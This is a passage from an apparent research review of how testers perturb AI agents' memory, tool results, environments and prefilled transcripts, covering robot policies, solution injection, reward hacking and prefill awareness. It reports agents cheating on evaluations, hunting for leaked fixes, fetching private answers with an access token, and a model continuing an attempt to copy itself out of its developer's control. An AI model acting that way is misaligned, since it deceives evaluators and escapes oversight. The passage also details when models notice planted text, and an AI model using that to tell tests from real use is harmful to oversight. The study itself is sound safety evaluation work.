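| Exact repeat | 0% |
| Smallest numerical change the computer could represent | 11.9% |
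| Another record with the same colour | 13.1% |
| Another record with a different colour | 14.2% |

A replacement that changed the colour had an effect only about one percentage point larger than one that kept it. Without the middle two rows, a tester could easily have taken 14.2% as evidence that the policy used the remembered colour. The tiny numerical change used the same installation procedure as the replacements, but the exact repeat did not, so the procedure may have caused some of the changes.

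The result leaves open whether the policy can use its memory, because the task displayed the colour again before the decision, success was close to chance, and the replacement records didn't always reach the policy intact. In a separate test, a simple scripted program read the records. Same-fact replacements changed none of its 401 decisions and different-fact replacements changed all of them, so the comparison can detect the use of a fact, at least in an easy case.

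### Editing one remembered event

Editing part of a history can show which event in it matters, whereas replacing the whole history shows only that something does. In *Chameleon*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that adds three seasonings in order, although the scene looks similar after each one. They fixed the internal query that the policy uses to search its memory and then edited the stored traces.

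The policy chose the seasoning that its memory indicated 93% of the time with the original traces and 87% of the time when the researchers swapped in a relevant trace from another episode. Accuracy was 90% when they removed irrelevant traces but fell to 40% when they removed the relevant one, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues note that this test covers the first two of their questions. It doesn't score the same action under two complete pasts, and some pairs could fail consistently in one direction even though the average is 87%.

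The order of events can matter as well as their content. In *TRACE*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) altered the histories of robots that had to choose a route or target based on an earlier cue. When they resampled or shifted a history but kept its order, agreement between the memory and the robot's choice averaged 94.5% of its normal level. Reversing the order reduced this to 41.6%.

### Policies that count time

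A policy may also respond to the length of its history instead of what happened in it. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a simulated robot that must pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 timestamped frames, sampled evenly over the episode. In the demonstrations it learned from, elapsed time alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 89% accuracy.

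When the researchers made the robot pause twice for five seconds, its successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50, and nearly all the failures were early button presses. They then repeated the pauses but kept the frames from the pauses out of the policy's memory and stopped the memory's clock. The number of successes returned to within three of the original 47. The physical interruption was the same in both conditions, so the failures came from what the policy had stored about the pauses.

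Changing only the time stamps had a similar effect. When the clock ran 1.5 times as fast, successes fell to 18 and every failure was an early press. Running it at half speed led to extra repetitions. A policy trained without time stamps still fell to 21 successes after pauses, because the uneventful frames took up space in its memory.

The Counterfactual Memory Audit keeps elapsed time equal across the two pasts, so a policy that counts time instead of repetitions would fail to tell them apart if they differed only in the number of repetitions. The audit would not show that the policy was counting time, but inserting a pause does.

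Passing a content swap doesn't rule out this problem either. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that a policy followed substituted locations, colours and demonstrations, and adjusted its count when researchers removed completed events from its history. But when Zhang and An made the robot roll its wrist back and forth without doing any work, the same policy succeeded in 38 of 50 episodes, compared with all 50 when they hid those movements from its memory.

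Relying on elapsed time is a hidden strategy only if the task isn't about time. In *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained robots to hold a button for 3.0 to 3.5 seconds, or to cross a passage six to nine seconds after a cue. Halving the time intervals supplied to the memory made the robots act later, and doubling them made the robots act earlier. The designers intended this dependence on elapsed time.

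## Changing what a language-model agent finds in its environment

Much of what a language-model agent knows about its task is ordinary text, such as a transcript, a notes file or the output of a command, so a tester can change it without modifying the network. Changing a robot's memory, by contrast, usually means editing numbers or stored images inside a running policy.

### Where the agent's information is held

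Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, separates the language model from its harness. The model is a trained network that takes in text and returns text. The harness is ordinary code that sends the model its input and carries out the commands it requests. The agent is the model working inside the harness. The harness keeps a history H, which starts with the task, and repeats a loop:

1. Send H and a list of tools to the model, which returns a response.
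2. Add the response to H.
3. If the response requests no tool, stop.
4. Otherwise run the tools, add their output to H and return to step 1.

At each call, all the information available to the model comes from its weights or from the transcript, H. The weights hold what it learned in training. In one of Gui's runs, for example, a model retrieved from its weights the fact that the public version of a program already contained the fix it was supposed to write. The agent's saved notes from earlier sessions, and everything else it can reach, such as files, websites and email, can affect the model only once their contents enter H.

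A session's transcript usually counts as internal state, and saved notes as external memory. But the transcript is external if the tester is studying the network alone, and the notes are internal if the agent under test is a product that includes a memory service. This choice affects what counts as a reset. Opening a new session clears the transcript but leaves the notes, so an agent that continues the task successfully may still depend on memory. The tester should therefore list which stores a perturbation changes and which it leaves alone.

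| Injection point | What the tester changes | When it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The text that the harness adds to H after a command | At the next step |
| File or service | The computer or website the agent is using | Only if the agent looks there |
| Persistent memory | Notes saved from earlier sessions | When the harness loads them or the agent searches them |

A tester can also rewrite the model's own earlier turns in H, which raises different problems. An agent that doesn't react to an injected file may never have seen it, so the tester has to measure exposure and response separately.

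### Complete answers left in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, made that separation by putting a complete solution to each task into the agent's environment, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents handle emails, notes and payments through text commands, it was an extra command, and the help page stated that it returned the complete solution.

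Discovery means that a command's output showed the agent that the solution existed. Interaction means that the agent then issued a command that referred to the solution, for example to open the file. Each agent made ten attempts per task.

| Agent | Terminal-Bench: discovered / used | SWE-Bench: discovered / used | AppWorld: discovered / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.54% / 0.53% |
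| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100% / 0.3% |
| Command A, fine-tuned on terminal tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The injected answers raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only 1.0 point on SWE-Bench and 2.6 on AppWorld.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most trials, agents ignore the solutions they discover. On Terminal-Bench, this is true of gpt-oss-120b and the older GLM-4.5, but not of the other two agents in the table, GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Command A. The table's percentages are shares of all runs. GLM-4.5 discovered the file in 91.8% of runs and used it in 35.2%. GLM-4.7 discovered it in 78.6% and used it in 49.9%, so it used the file in about 63% of the runs in which it discovered it. The rate for the fine-tuned Command A was also about 63%.

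Repeated attempts also change the picture. If an agent uses the answer in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that it does so at least once in k attempts is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that uses the answer in 2 of 10 attempts scores 0.2 for one attempt and 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.78 for five. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the answer at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 67.4% of SWE-Bench tasks, but only 5.3% of AppWorld tasks. On the first two benchmarks, it could use the answer but did so unreliably.

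The prompts also differed between benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench prompt included an instruction to investigate every file the agent discovered. The AppWorld prompt included an instruction to open the help page, which explains the near-total discovery there, and the SWE-Bench prompt listed five steps for fixing a bug. Removing the instruction to investigate files, while still instructing the agent to explore, lowered gpt-oss-120b's use of the answer on Terminal-Bench from 37.1% to 29.3%. Some of the gap between benchmarks may therefore come from the prompts.

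### Tools, reasoning and training data

A larger reasoning budget had the clearest effect. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b used the answer at each of its three settings.

| Reasoning | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 27.9% | 5.3% | 0% |
| High | 37.1% | 17.4% | 0.5% |

On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning also led more runs to discover the file, but that doesn't explain the increase in its use. Among runs that discovered it, the share that used it rose from 18% to 46%.

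Giving agents a file-editing tool in addition to a command line made them less likely to use the answer on SWE-Bench. Engländer and colleagues say that removing the editor roughly doubles interaction, which is accurate for one of their two harnesses, SWE-agent, where gpt-oss-120b's rate rose from 8.4% to 16.0%. In the other, Terminus, it rose from 11.3% to 17.4%, and a fine-tuned model's rate rose only from 19.0% to 21.5%. The editor also improved success rates in all four comparisons, even though agents used the answer less often when they had it.

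To study the effect of training data, the team fine-tuned Cohere's Command A model on different sets of tasks. On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld tasks used the answer in 3.7% of runs, against 6.3% for the version trained on more varied terminal tasks. The AppWorld version solved more tasks on the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but slightly fewer within ten attempts. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on software bugs used the answer more often than the terminal version (21.5% against 14.8%). Narrow training may reduce attention to unexpected information, but training on similar tasks doesn't always do so.

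The model without the task-specific training was also too weak to serve as a baseline, since it solved only about 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. The training examples were the shortest successful runs of gpt-oss-120b, and in those runs it probably rarely stopped to look at anything unexpected.

### Are these agents open-loop?

Current language-model agents read command output to decide what to type next. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b used the help page selectively, listing "solution" among the available apps and then opening the instructions for the phone app. Engländer and colleagues describe current agents as "open-loop sequence generators" that fetch the information they expect and don't revise their strategy, but this is wrong in the sense of "open-loop" used for the hotel guests and maze agents.

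The narrower claim, that agents fail to notice what they weren't looking for, has better support. But an agent might also leave an answer unused because it suspects a trap or considers using it cheating. To check, the team had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning after each discovery they didn't act on. It found no case of a suspected trap. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without pursuing it in 44.6% of such runs, so it had often noticed the file without treating it as important.

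This evidence covers only what the agents wrote down. The classification had no category for a rule against cheating, although an agent with such a rule might have fallen under "prefers its own approach", which never exceeded 4.9%. Renaming the file gave more persuasive evidence. When the team named it README.md, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost exactly as often as solution.sh. An agent avoiding leaked answers would have had no reason to avoid a README file it hadn't opened.

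The answers were in place before the run began, so solution injection in its basic form is not a mid-episode perturbation. The agent decides when it meets the answer, and the run has no earlier period without the answer for comparison. An agent may also regard a file that was there from the start as part of the materials it was given, and respond differently to one that appears halfway through.

In one variant, the researchers intervened mid-run. When gpt-oss-120b first discovered the file, they inserted a user message asking it to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use of the answer rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. This suggests that inattention was part of the problem, although the message may also have worked as a hint or as permission. Inserting an unrelated message at the same moment would have helped separate these effects.

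A more direct test would use a snapshot of the run, saved just after the agent lists its files. The tester would continue from the snapshot in two sets of branches, one with the original listing and one with the answer file's name deleted. If each later action is equally common in both sets, the name had no effect on what the agent did. This comparison doesn't depend on what the agent writes in its reasoning.

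### Newer models that look for the answer

Many newer models search for answers they weren't given. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software bugs. In 63% of its successful runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting retrieved the published fix, usually from the web, instead of working it out.

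Cursor then removed the projects' version history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6's fell by less than a point. If 63% of Opus 4.8's original successes relied on a retrieved fix, it used one on about 55 of every 100 tasks, yet it solved only about 14 fewer under the restrictions. The model could probably have solved most of those bugs without looking up the fix, so retrieving an answer is weak evidence that an agent needed it.

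Gui tested what models do when there is no existing fix to find. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 difficult software tasks, with the network blocked and later versions of the code removed. Most models still searched for the fix in the version history, in deleted data or across the whole disk, mainly on the harder tasks. One DeepSeek model wrote that the setup looked like a benchmark and that such setups sometimes leave the fix behind.

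Opus 4.8 was the exception, and Gui flagged it on only one task, a build-system repair that normally involves inspecting installed packages. Gui also counted failed attempts to reach the internet, so the blocked network doesn't explain why Cursor's result was different. The two studies used different tasks, harnesses and instructions, and Jain notes that telling models to keep working without stopping increased their attempts.

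Gui attributes the searching to training environments that leaked their answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) shows that models can learn from such leaks, since its models earned rewards during training by copying fixes from version history and leftover copies of the code. Gui had no access to the tested models' training, so this explanation of their behavior is plausible but unproven.

The type of shortcut matters as well as the age of the model. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in data that agents had to model. In one task, records from the same user appeared in both the training and test data, so an agent could look up the user's past values instead of learning a general rule. Agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and an explicit rule against doing so lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven agents,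 76.1%, although its score had barely fallen when Cursor sealed the environment.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, about tests in which models break into simulated computer systems. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear trend with capability. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

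AISI also found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. This weakens Engländer and colleagues' argument from silence, since an agent can evidently act on or against a consideration without writing it down.

Testers sometimes accidentally leave solutions where agents can get them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found the answer to a security challenge in a configuration file. *SlackBench* (2026) reports rare cases in which agents used an access token to fetch the reference answers from a private repository.

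These studies show that the low rates in Engländer and colleagues' experiments don't hold for language-model agents in general, though none of them repeats solution injection on newer models. A low rate in a newer model would be harder to interpret, because a model trained not to use leaked answers would score as low as one that failed to notice them.

Varying the instructions could show whether an agent doesn't use the answer because it regards doing so as cheating or because it hasn't noticed it. Telling the agent that it may use any file should make it use the answer more often in the first case, but permission alone should make little difference in the second. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach on a larger scale, varying 12 features of the environment to measure how each affects unsanctioned behaviour.

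### False results and a fallback condition

Injecting a tool result ensures that the agent encounters the change. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the agent's prompt, tools and settings fixed and varied only whether the tools returned faithful results, misleading results or none. With no results, the agent went through the same loop but had to rely on its own knowledge, which the researchers call the fallback.

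In HotpotQA, agents answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and the score measures word overlap with the correct answer. In FEVER, they judge whether evidence supports a claim. In both tasks, the misleading results were paragraphs from the wrong pages. The last row of the table comes from a smaller test on school mathematics problems, where the calculator returned wrong numbers.

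| Task and model | Faithful | Absent | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The no-evidence fallback separates the effect of losing evidence from the effect of being misled. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B lost 22.5 points when it had no evidence and a further 17.6 when the evidence was misleading. Comparing only faithful and misleading results would have shown that the agent depends on its tools, but not that misleading results were worse than none.

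The paper attributes this extra loss to excessive trust, but the retrieval scores don't establish that. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps when the paragraphs were misleading, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps. An agent that never answers would score as badly as one that believes a false paragraph. The FEVER scores also suggest missing answers, because guessing among the three labels should give about 33%, well above 3.1% or 11.0%. Counting false and missing answers separately would settle the question. The calculator result is better evidence of misplaced trust, since a wrong number is easy to copy into an answer.

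In another condition, the first search returned a misleading page about a related topic and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when all results were faithful and 9.5 when every search returned only misleading pages of this kind. The agent could therefore recover from one bad result if good ones followed. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that corrupting only the first result caused a large share of the total damage to this model. The type of corruption may explain the difference.

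Warning the agents that their tools might be unreliable raised HotpotQA scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points when 30% to 70% of results were corrupt. Zhang and colleagues also tried an automatic filter that repeated each search and discarded inconsistent results. The filter blocked every corrupted result in Qwen2.5-7B's runs, but it raised that model's score by at most 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by up to 4.8, since removing bad evidence helps only if the agent can do reasonably well without it.

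Changing only the returned text shifted Qwen2.5-7B's score by 40 points, which is further evidence against the open-loop description. Agents may rely heavily on results they asked for and overlook information they come across by chance. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and GPT-4o and the small open models tested are far behind current systems.

### False entries in persistent memory

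In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a small study of persistent memory. Their benchmark has agents use real applications, such as calendars and email, and scores the final state of the computer out of 100. For four tasks, they moved key requirements from the instructions into the saved memory of an agent running Qwen3.5-Plus. They then added irrelevant entries ("noise"), plausible but wrong rules ("misleading") or inconsistent versions of the same facts ("conflict").

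| Task | Unaltered memory | Noise | Misleading | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference tracker | 77 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Benchmark administrator | 85 | 56 | 35 | 49 |
| Competitor radar | 62 | 57 | 55 | 55 |
| Email triage | 45 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Average | 67.3 | 44.0 | 33.8 | 37.3 |

The noise condition is the most useful for interpreting the results, because it disturbs the memory but leaves the correct facts in place. Noise lowers the average score by 23.3 points and misleading entries lower it by 33.5, so only about 10 points can be due to the false content. The noise figure depends heavily on the conference task, whose identical scores in all three conditions suggest that the agent failed in the same way each time. Without that task, noise lowers the average score by 13 points.

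Liang and colleagues present the study as diagnostic evidence, not a conclusion about their whole benchmark. It covers one model and four tasks, with the model's reasoning switched off. Differences as small as those on the competitor task could be due to chance. The scores also don't show whether the agent followed the false rules or did the task badly. Because the altered memory was in place when each run began, the study doesn't test how an agent responds when its memory changes during a task.

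*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) uses a sequence closer to a mid-episode test. A memory system first stores a fact. A later session contains either a valid correction or an unreliable claim, and the researchers then ask what is true now, what was true before and where the information came from. They ran 56 such episodes on six memory systems, using the same language model to answer from each system's memory. Overall accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 88.4%, compared with 88.8% when the model could read the whole history.

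Because the same model answered every time, most of that range must come from differences in what each memory system kept and retrieved. One system may overwrite a correct note with a false one while another keeps both, so two agents built on the same model can respond differently to the same injected claim. A tester who alters persistent memory should log what the memory system then passes to the model, because the model may not receive the text as written.

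## Rewriting a language model's own earlier turns

A tester can rewrite the model's own words in its transcript, as well as tool results and notes. The inserted text is called a prefill. The model has no separate record of what it wrote, so it can detect a prefill only from the transcript.

The tester can prefill the model's reasoning (which many models write out before they answer), the opening words of an answer, or a complete earlier turn. The tester then checks whether the model continues in the direction of the prefill or reverts to what it does without one.

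The logic resembles that of the push in the T-maze. A model that reverts seems to have a stable disposition, one that holds even when its own recorded words contradict it, while a model that continues seems to be following the transcript. But a language model may also revert because the text doesn't read like its own, in which case the test has measured how well the model detects tampering rather than its disposition.

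### Mistakes planted in written reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) uses a prefill to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The prefill keeps the model's reasoning up to a chosen step and replaces that step with a mistaken one. The model continues from there, and the test measures how often the final answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it beforehand and written the reasoning as a justification.

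*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer despite an error planted in their reasoning. A model that does so may have corrected the error, or it may have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. To help distinguish the two, the paper describes a variant in which the tester hides the question, so the model has only the corrupted reasoning to work from. A model that still answers correctly has probably corrected the error, while one that succeeds only when it can see the question may have solved the problem again.

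The effect of planted text also depends on its source. *Thought Branches* (2025) covers scenarios in which a model may blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context all had effects close to zero. They often seemed out of place, and the models ignored them or quickly overwrote them. Replacements that the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or the whistleblowing.

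A planted mistake that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on its written reasoning. Regenerated text doesn't inflate every effect. Replacing sentences about self-preservation made little difference, regardless of where the replacement came from.

These tests also need an unedited baseline. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) measures recovery as the gap between a model's performance with a planted thought and without one. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) applies seven kinds of edit at fixed steps, so testers can compare early and late disruptions.

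### Arguing against a model's own preference

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether models recognise such edits. It uses 1,527 everyday choices, such as whether to play indie or blockbuster games. It avoids harmful content because a model may refuse to continue it without realising that anyone has tampered with the transcript.

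The researchers asked each question in seven paraphrases and kept it for a given model only if the model chose the same option every time. A model that chose at random would do this with probability 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64, so about 24 questions would pass by chance. They kept 652 for Claude Opus 4.5, so most of them reflect a real preference.

The researchers then made three kinds of edit:

- **Reasoning.** They started a passage of reasoning that leaned toward one option and broke it off mid-sentence.
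- **Opening.** They wrote roughly the first 25 words of the answer.
- **Past turn.** They wrote a complete earlier answer, then had the user ask for a final choice.

In the main experiment, the model under test wrote these texts itself when instructed to argue for a given option. Opposite-direction edits used arguments against the model's usual preference, while same-direction edits used arguments for it and so altered the transcript without pushing the model toward a different option.

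Wang and colleagues measured resistance and detection. They counted a model as resisting if another model judged that its final position differed from the one in the edit. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Opus 4.5 detected 34% of opposing edits to its reasoning, 35% of opposing openings and 9% of opposing past turns. It never flagged an untouched response. Its accuracy fell in every condition when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. Under the strongest form of questioning, it detected 95% of the edits to its reasoning. The 9–35% range is therefore a lower bound on what the model can detect when asked, and it doesn't measure how often the model notices edits without being asked.

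### Noticing and reverting

Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). The correlation is between rates across models, edit types and directions, so it doesn't show whether a model tends to revert in the trials where it flags an edit. The breakdown for Opus 4.5 is more useful, and the table gives its approximate percentages for opposing edits. The first and last columns follow from the other two and the overall detection rates.

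| Edit | Flagged and reverted | Reverted only | Flagged only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 23 | 25 | 11 | 41 |
| Opening | 7 | 12 | 28 | 53 |
| Past turn | 5 | 28 | 4 | 63 |

After edits to its reasoning, Opus reverted in about 68% of the trials it flagged and 38% of those it didn't. After edits to its openings, it reverted in about 20% of flagged trials and 18% of unflagged ones. So flagging and reverting were associated for edited reasoning, which the overall correlation doesn't show.

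Even there, noticing the edit may not have caused the reversion. The researchers asked about tampering only after the model had answered, when a reversion would already have created a mismatch between its reasoning and its answer. In one trial, Opus said it was suspicious because its reasoning had favoured saltwater but its answer was freshwater. About half of its explanations for flagging a past turn cited such a contradiction.

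Warning Opus in advance, through a system prompt, that someone might have inserted text raised its resistance to opposing edits by 17 to 45 percentage points. But the same prompt included an instruction to refuse to be steered by foreign content, so Opus may have just been following that instruction. The share of answers scored as resistance also rose when its past turns had not been edited, from 1% to 12%.

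A model can also react to foreign text without being able to report it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models are about their next word, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, and the sum runs over all of them. H is zero when one option has a probability of 1 and about 0.69 when two options are equally likely. Five models were given answers to the same 20 prompts, and for each model H was lower on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially zero for the smallest models, which had about 2 billion.

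G. and Lindsey found that explicit reports of a prefill rely on a different internal mechanism from this change in uncertainty, so a "me" answer doesn't show that the edit had no effect on the model. Greater uncertainty might also make a model more likely to depart from the prefilled course of action, which would look like resistance even if the model hadn't recognised the edit or objected to its content.

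### Style, tags and success

Wang and colleagues found that Opus's detection of edits depended heavily on style. When another model rephrased an edit but kept its arguments, the odds that Opus flagged it rose by a factor of 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 25% to about 61%. Rephrasing had little consistent effect on resistance. The direction of the edit affected resistance much more than detection, multiplying the odds of resistance by 32 and the odds of detection by only 1.7. The large effect on resistance is unsurprising, because Opus would have to abandon its own preference to resist an edit that agreed with it.

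The researchers also made edits that imitated the model more closely, by supplying five of its unedited answers as examples. Opus's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%, and resistance fell by less.

This result casts doubt on Opus's explanations for flagging edits. When Opus flagged an edit to its reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible tag that marks the start of a reasoning passage. The tag was visible because Opus doesn't let users prefill its hidden reasoning, so the researchers had put the passage and its tag in the answer. But the closely imitated edits presumably carried the same tag, and Opus flagged only 6% of them. Opus may have responded to the style and then named the tag because it was the most obvious feature.

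At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the edits in pirate dialect, in capital letters and in cute internet baby talk. Opus flagged about 90% of them. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of the text in capitals and 96% of the baby talk. Wang and colleagues conclude that models with low detection rates hadn't been shown text different enough from their own. That doesn't explain the results for Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, which flagged only 4.4% and 7.5% of the baby talk and almost none of the text in the other two styles.

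Longer agent transcripts contain other clues to who wrote them. In one experiment, models read records of agents fixing software bugs and said whether they had written them. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were more likely to claim a successful run as their own than a failed one. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The test software also added a clue that some messages weren't the model's own. Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, stores an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message. When the researchers reloaded saved transcripts, Inspect sometimes appended this identifier to the message as a coded tag. The transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the model under test received it, and Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags lowered Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts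 from 34% to 10%. On software tasks the rate rose from 43% to 51%, a difference of only four transcripts, with 47 in each condition.

The effect of the question also varied with the material. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on foreign and untouched text) to 96% for opposing edits to its reasoning. On the software transcripts, the version of the question that invited reasoning lowered it from 80% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A detection rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, transcript and question tested.

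### Transcripts of misconduct

Safety testers use prefills because serious misconduct is rare in ordinary runs. They can give a model a transcript in which it has apparently begun something harmful, then see whether it continues. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic analysis, which found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had started one.

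The researchers' own version used 500 synthetic transcripts in which agents stole model weights, sabotaged research or accessed data without permission. They cut each transcript just before a harmful message in its last quarter and let the model write the next message. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

Wang and colleagues explain why such a result could be reassuring. To pass consistently, a model with bad dispositions would have to distinguish a planted history from misconduct it had really begun, then object to the planted one every time and never to the real one. This is hard for a model that can't recognise a prefill, but much less so for one that can.

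After continuing a transcript, each model said whether it had produced the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. It was right each time, but a model that disowned all misconduct, including its own, would have done at least as well. A control would require transcripts of real misconduct by Opus 4.5, which are hard to obtain. The software tasks did have controls, which showed that the later Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost everything, including most of its own successful runs.

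A separate test on 331 questions about ethics, deception and the pursuit of power suggests that a model can revert simply because the content conflicts with its preferences. After opposing edits to its reasoning, Opus 4.5 reverted in 86.8% of cases, compared with 48.7% for everyday preferences, while its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. In the 493 continuations in which it reverted after any type of edit, it almost never attributed the text to someone else, and instead treated the question as loaded or the earlier answer as its own mistake.

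### What models do when nobody asks

Models rarely mention a prefill unless someone asks about it. Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations, using several kinds of replacement, and tested 14 models. When they asked the models how likely it was that a given turn had come from elsewhere, Opus 4.6 did best, rating a random replacement as more suspicious than a random original about 80% of the time. When they only asked the models to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

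In one conversation, the researchers replaced a reply about a painful personal conflict with an unrelated passage about a programming tool. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100%. When continuing the conversation, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the passage. A reply that doesn't mention an edit is therefore poor evidence that the model would fail to recognise it. In the preference test, too, about 40% of the responses in which Opus 4.5 reverted to its usual answer didn't acknowledge the prefill.

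The original turns in this experiment came from public collections of conversations, not from the models under test. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't fit the others, which is easier to study across models than whether it can recognise its own writing. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), an earlier post by some of the same researchers, had also described the ability as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

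### Interpreting a reversion

A model that reverts after an edit may be disposed to behave well, may dislike the particular text, or may have noticed the edit, and more than one of these can be true. For everyday preferences, noticing an unfamiliar style seems to explain little of Opus 4.5's behaviour, since rephrasing the edits greatly increased detection but hardly changed resistance. This may not hold for misconduct transcripts, where the wrongdoing itself may lead a model to suspect a test.

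It is harder to tell whether a model has a good disposition or is only reacting against the prefilled text. A model may refuse to continue a page of blatant wrongdoing that someone else wrote, yet still take a small first step toward the same wrongdoing by itself. A tester could examine this more directly by starting from harmless text that the model produced and sampling its next step many times. But the tester would then have to wait for a rare event, and avoiding that wait is the main advantage of a prefill.

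Continuing from the edited text is also ambiguous, because the model may still hold its original preference. In 28% of trials with an opposing opening, Opus 4.5 followed the edit and afterwards identified it as not its own. It may have recognised this only when the researchers asked, or it may have treated the opening as an implicit request to argue that side.

Wang and colleagues recommend that testers measure prefill awareness for each model, report detection and resistance separately, and make prefills more realistic in high-stakes tests. They also advise checking the raw requests sent to the model, because the ordinary transcript viewer had hidden Inspect's tags. They think developers should track prefill awareness before releasing a model.

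Of these measures, imitating the model's own answers has the best evidence. Providing examples of those answers matters, because merely instructing one model to write in another's style made several of the tested models slightly more suspicious in the conversation experiment. Testers should also confirm a low detection rate after imitation with the strongest available question, since an ordinary question failed to reveal most of the edits that Opus 4.5 could recognise. For reasoning, the regenerated text in *Thought Branches* avoids the problem because the model wrote it in the same context, but this limits the tester to things the model could say there.

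Training models to report prefills looks less promising. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) found that none of ten open-weight models reliably recognised harmful text that a prefill had led it to write. Fine-tuning made the models better at flagging such text, but the improvement didn't carry over to differently worded questions. Fine-tuning also made most of them more likely to go along with a harmful prefill. The paper recommends screening outputs with an independent system instead.

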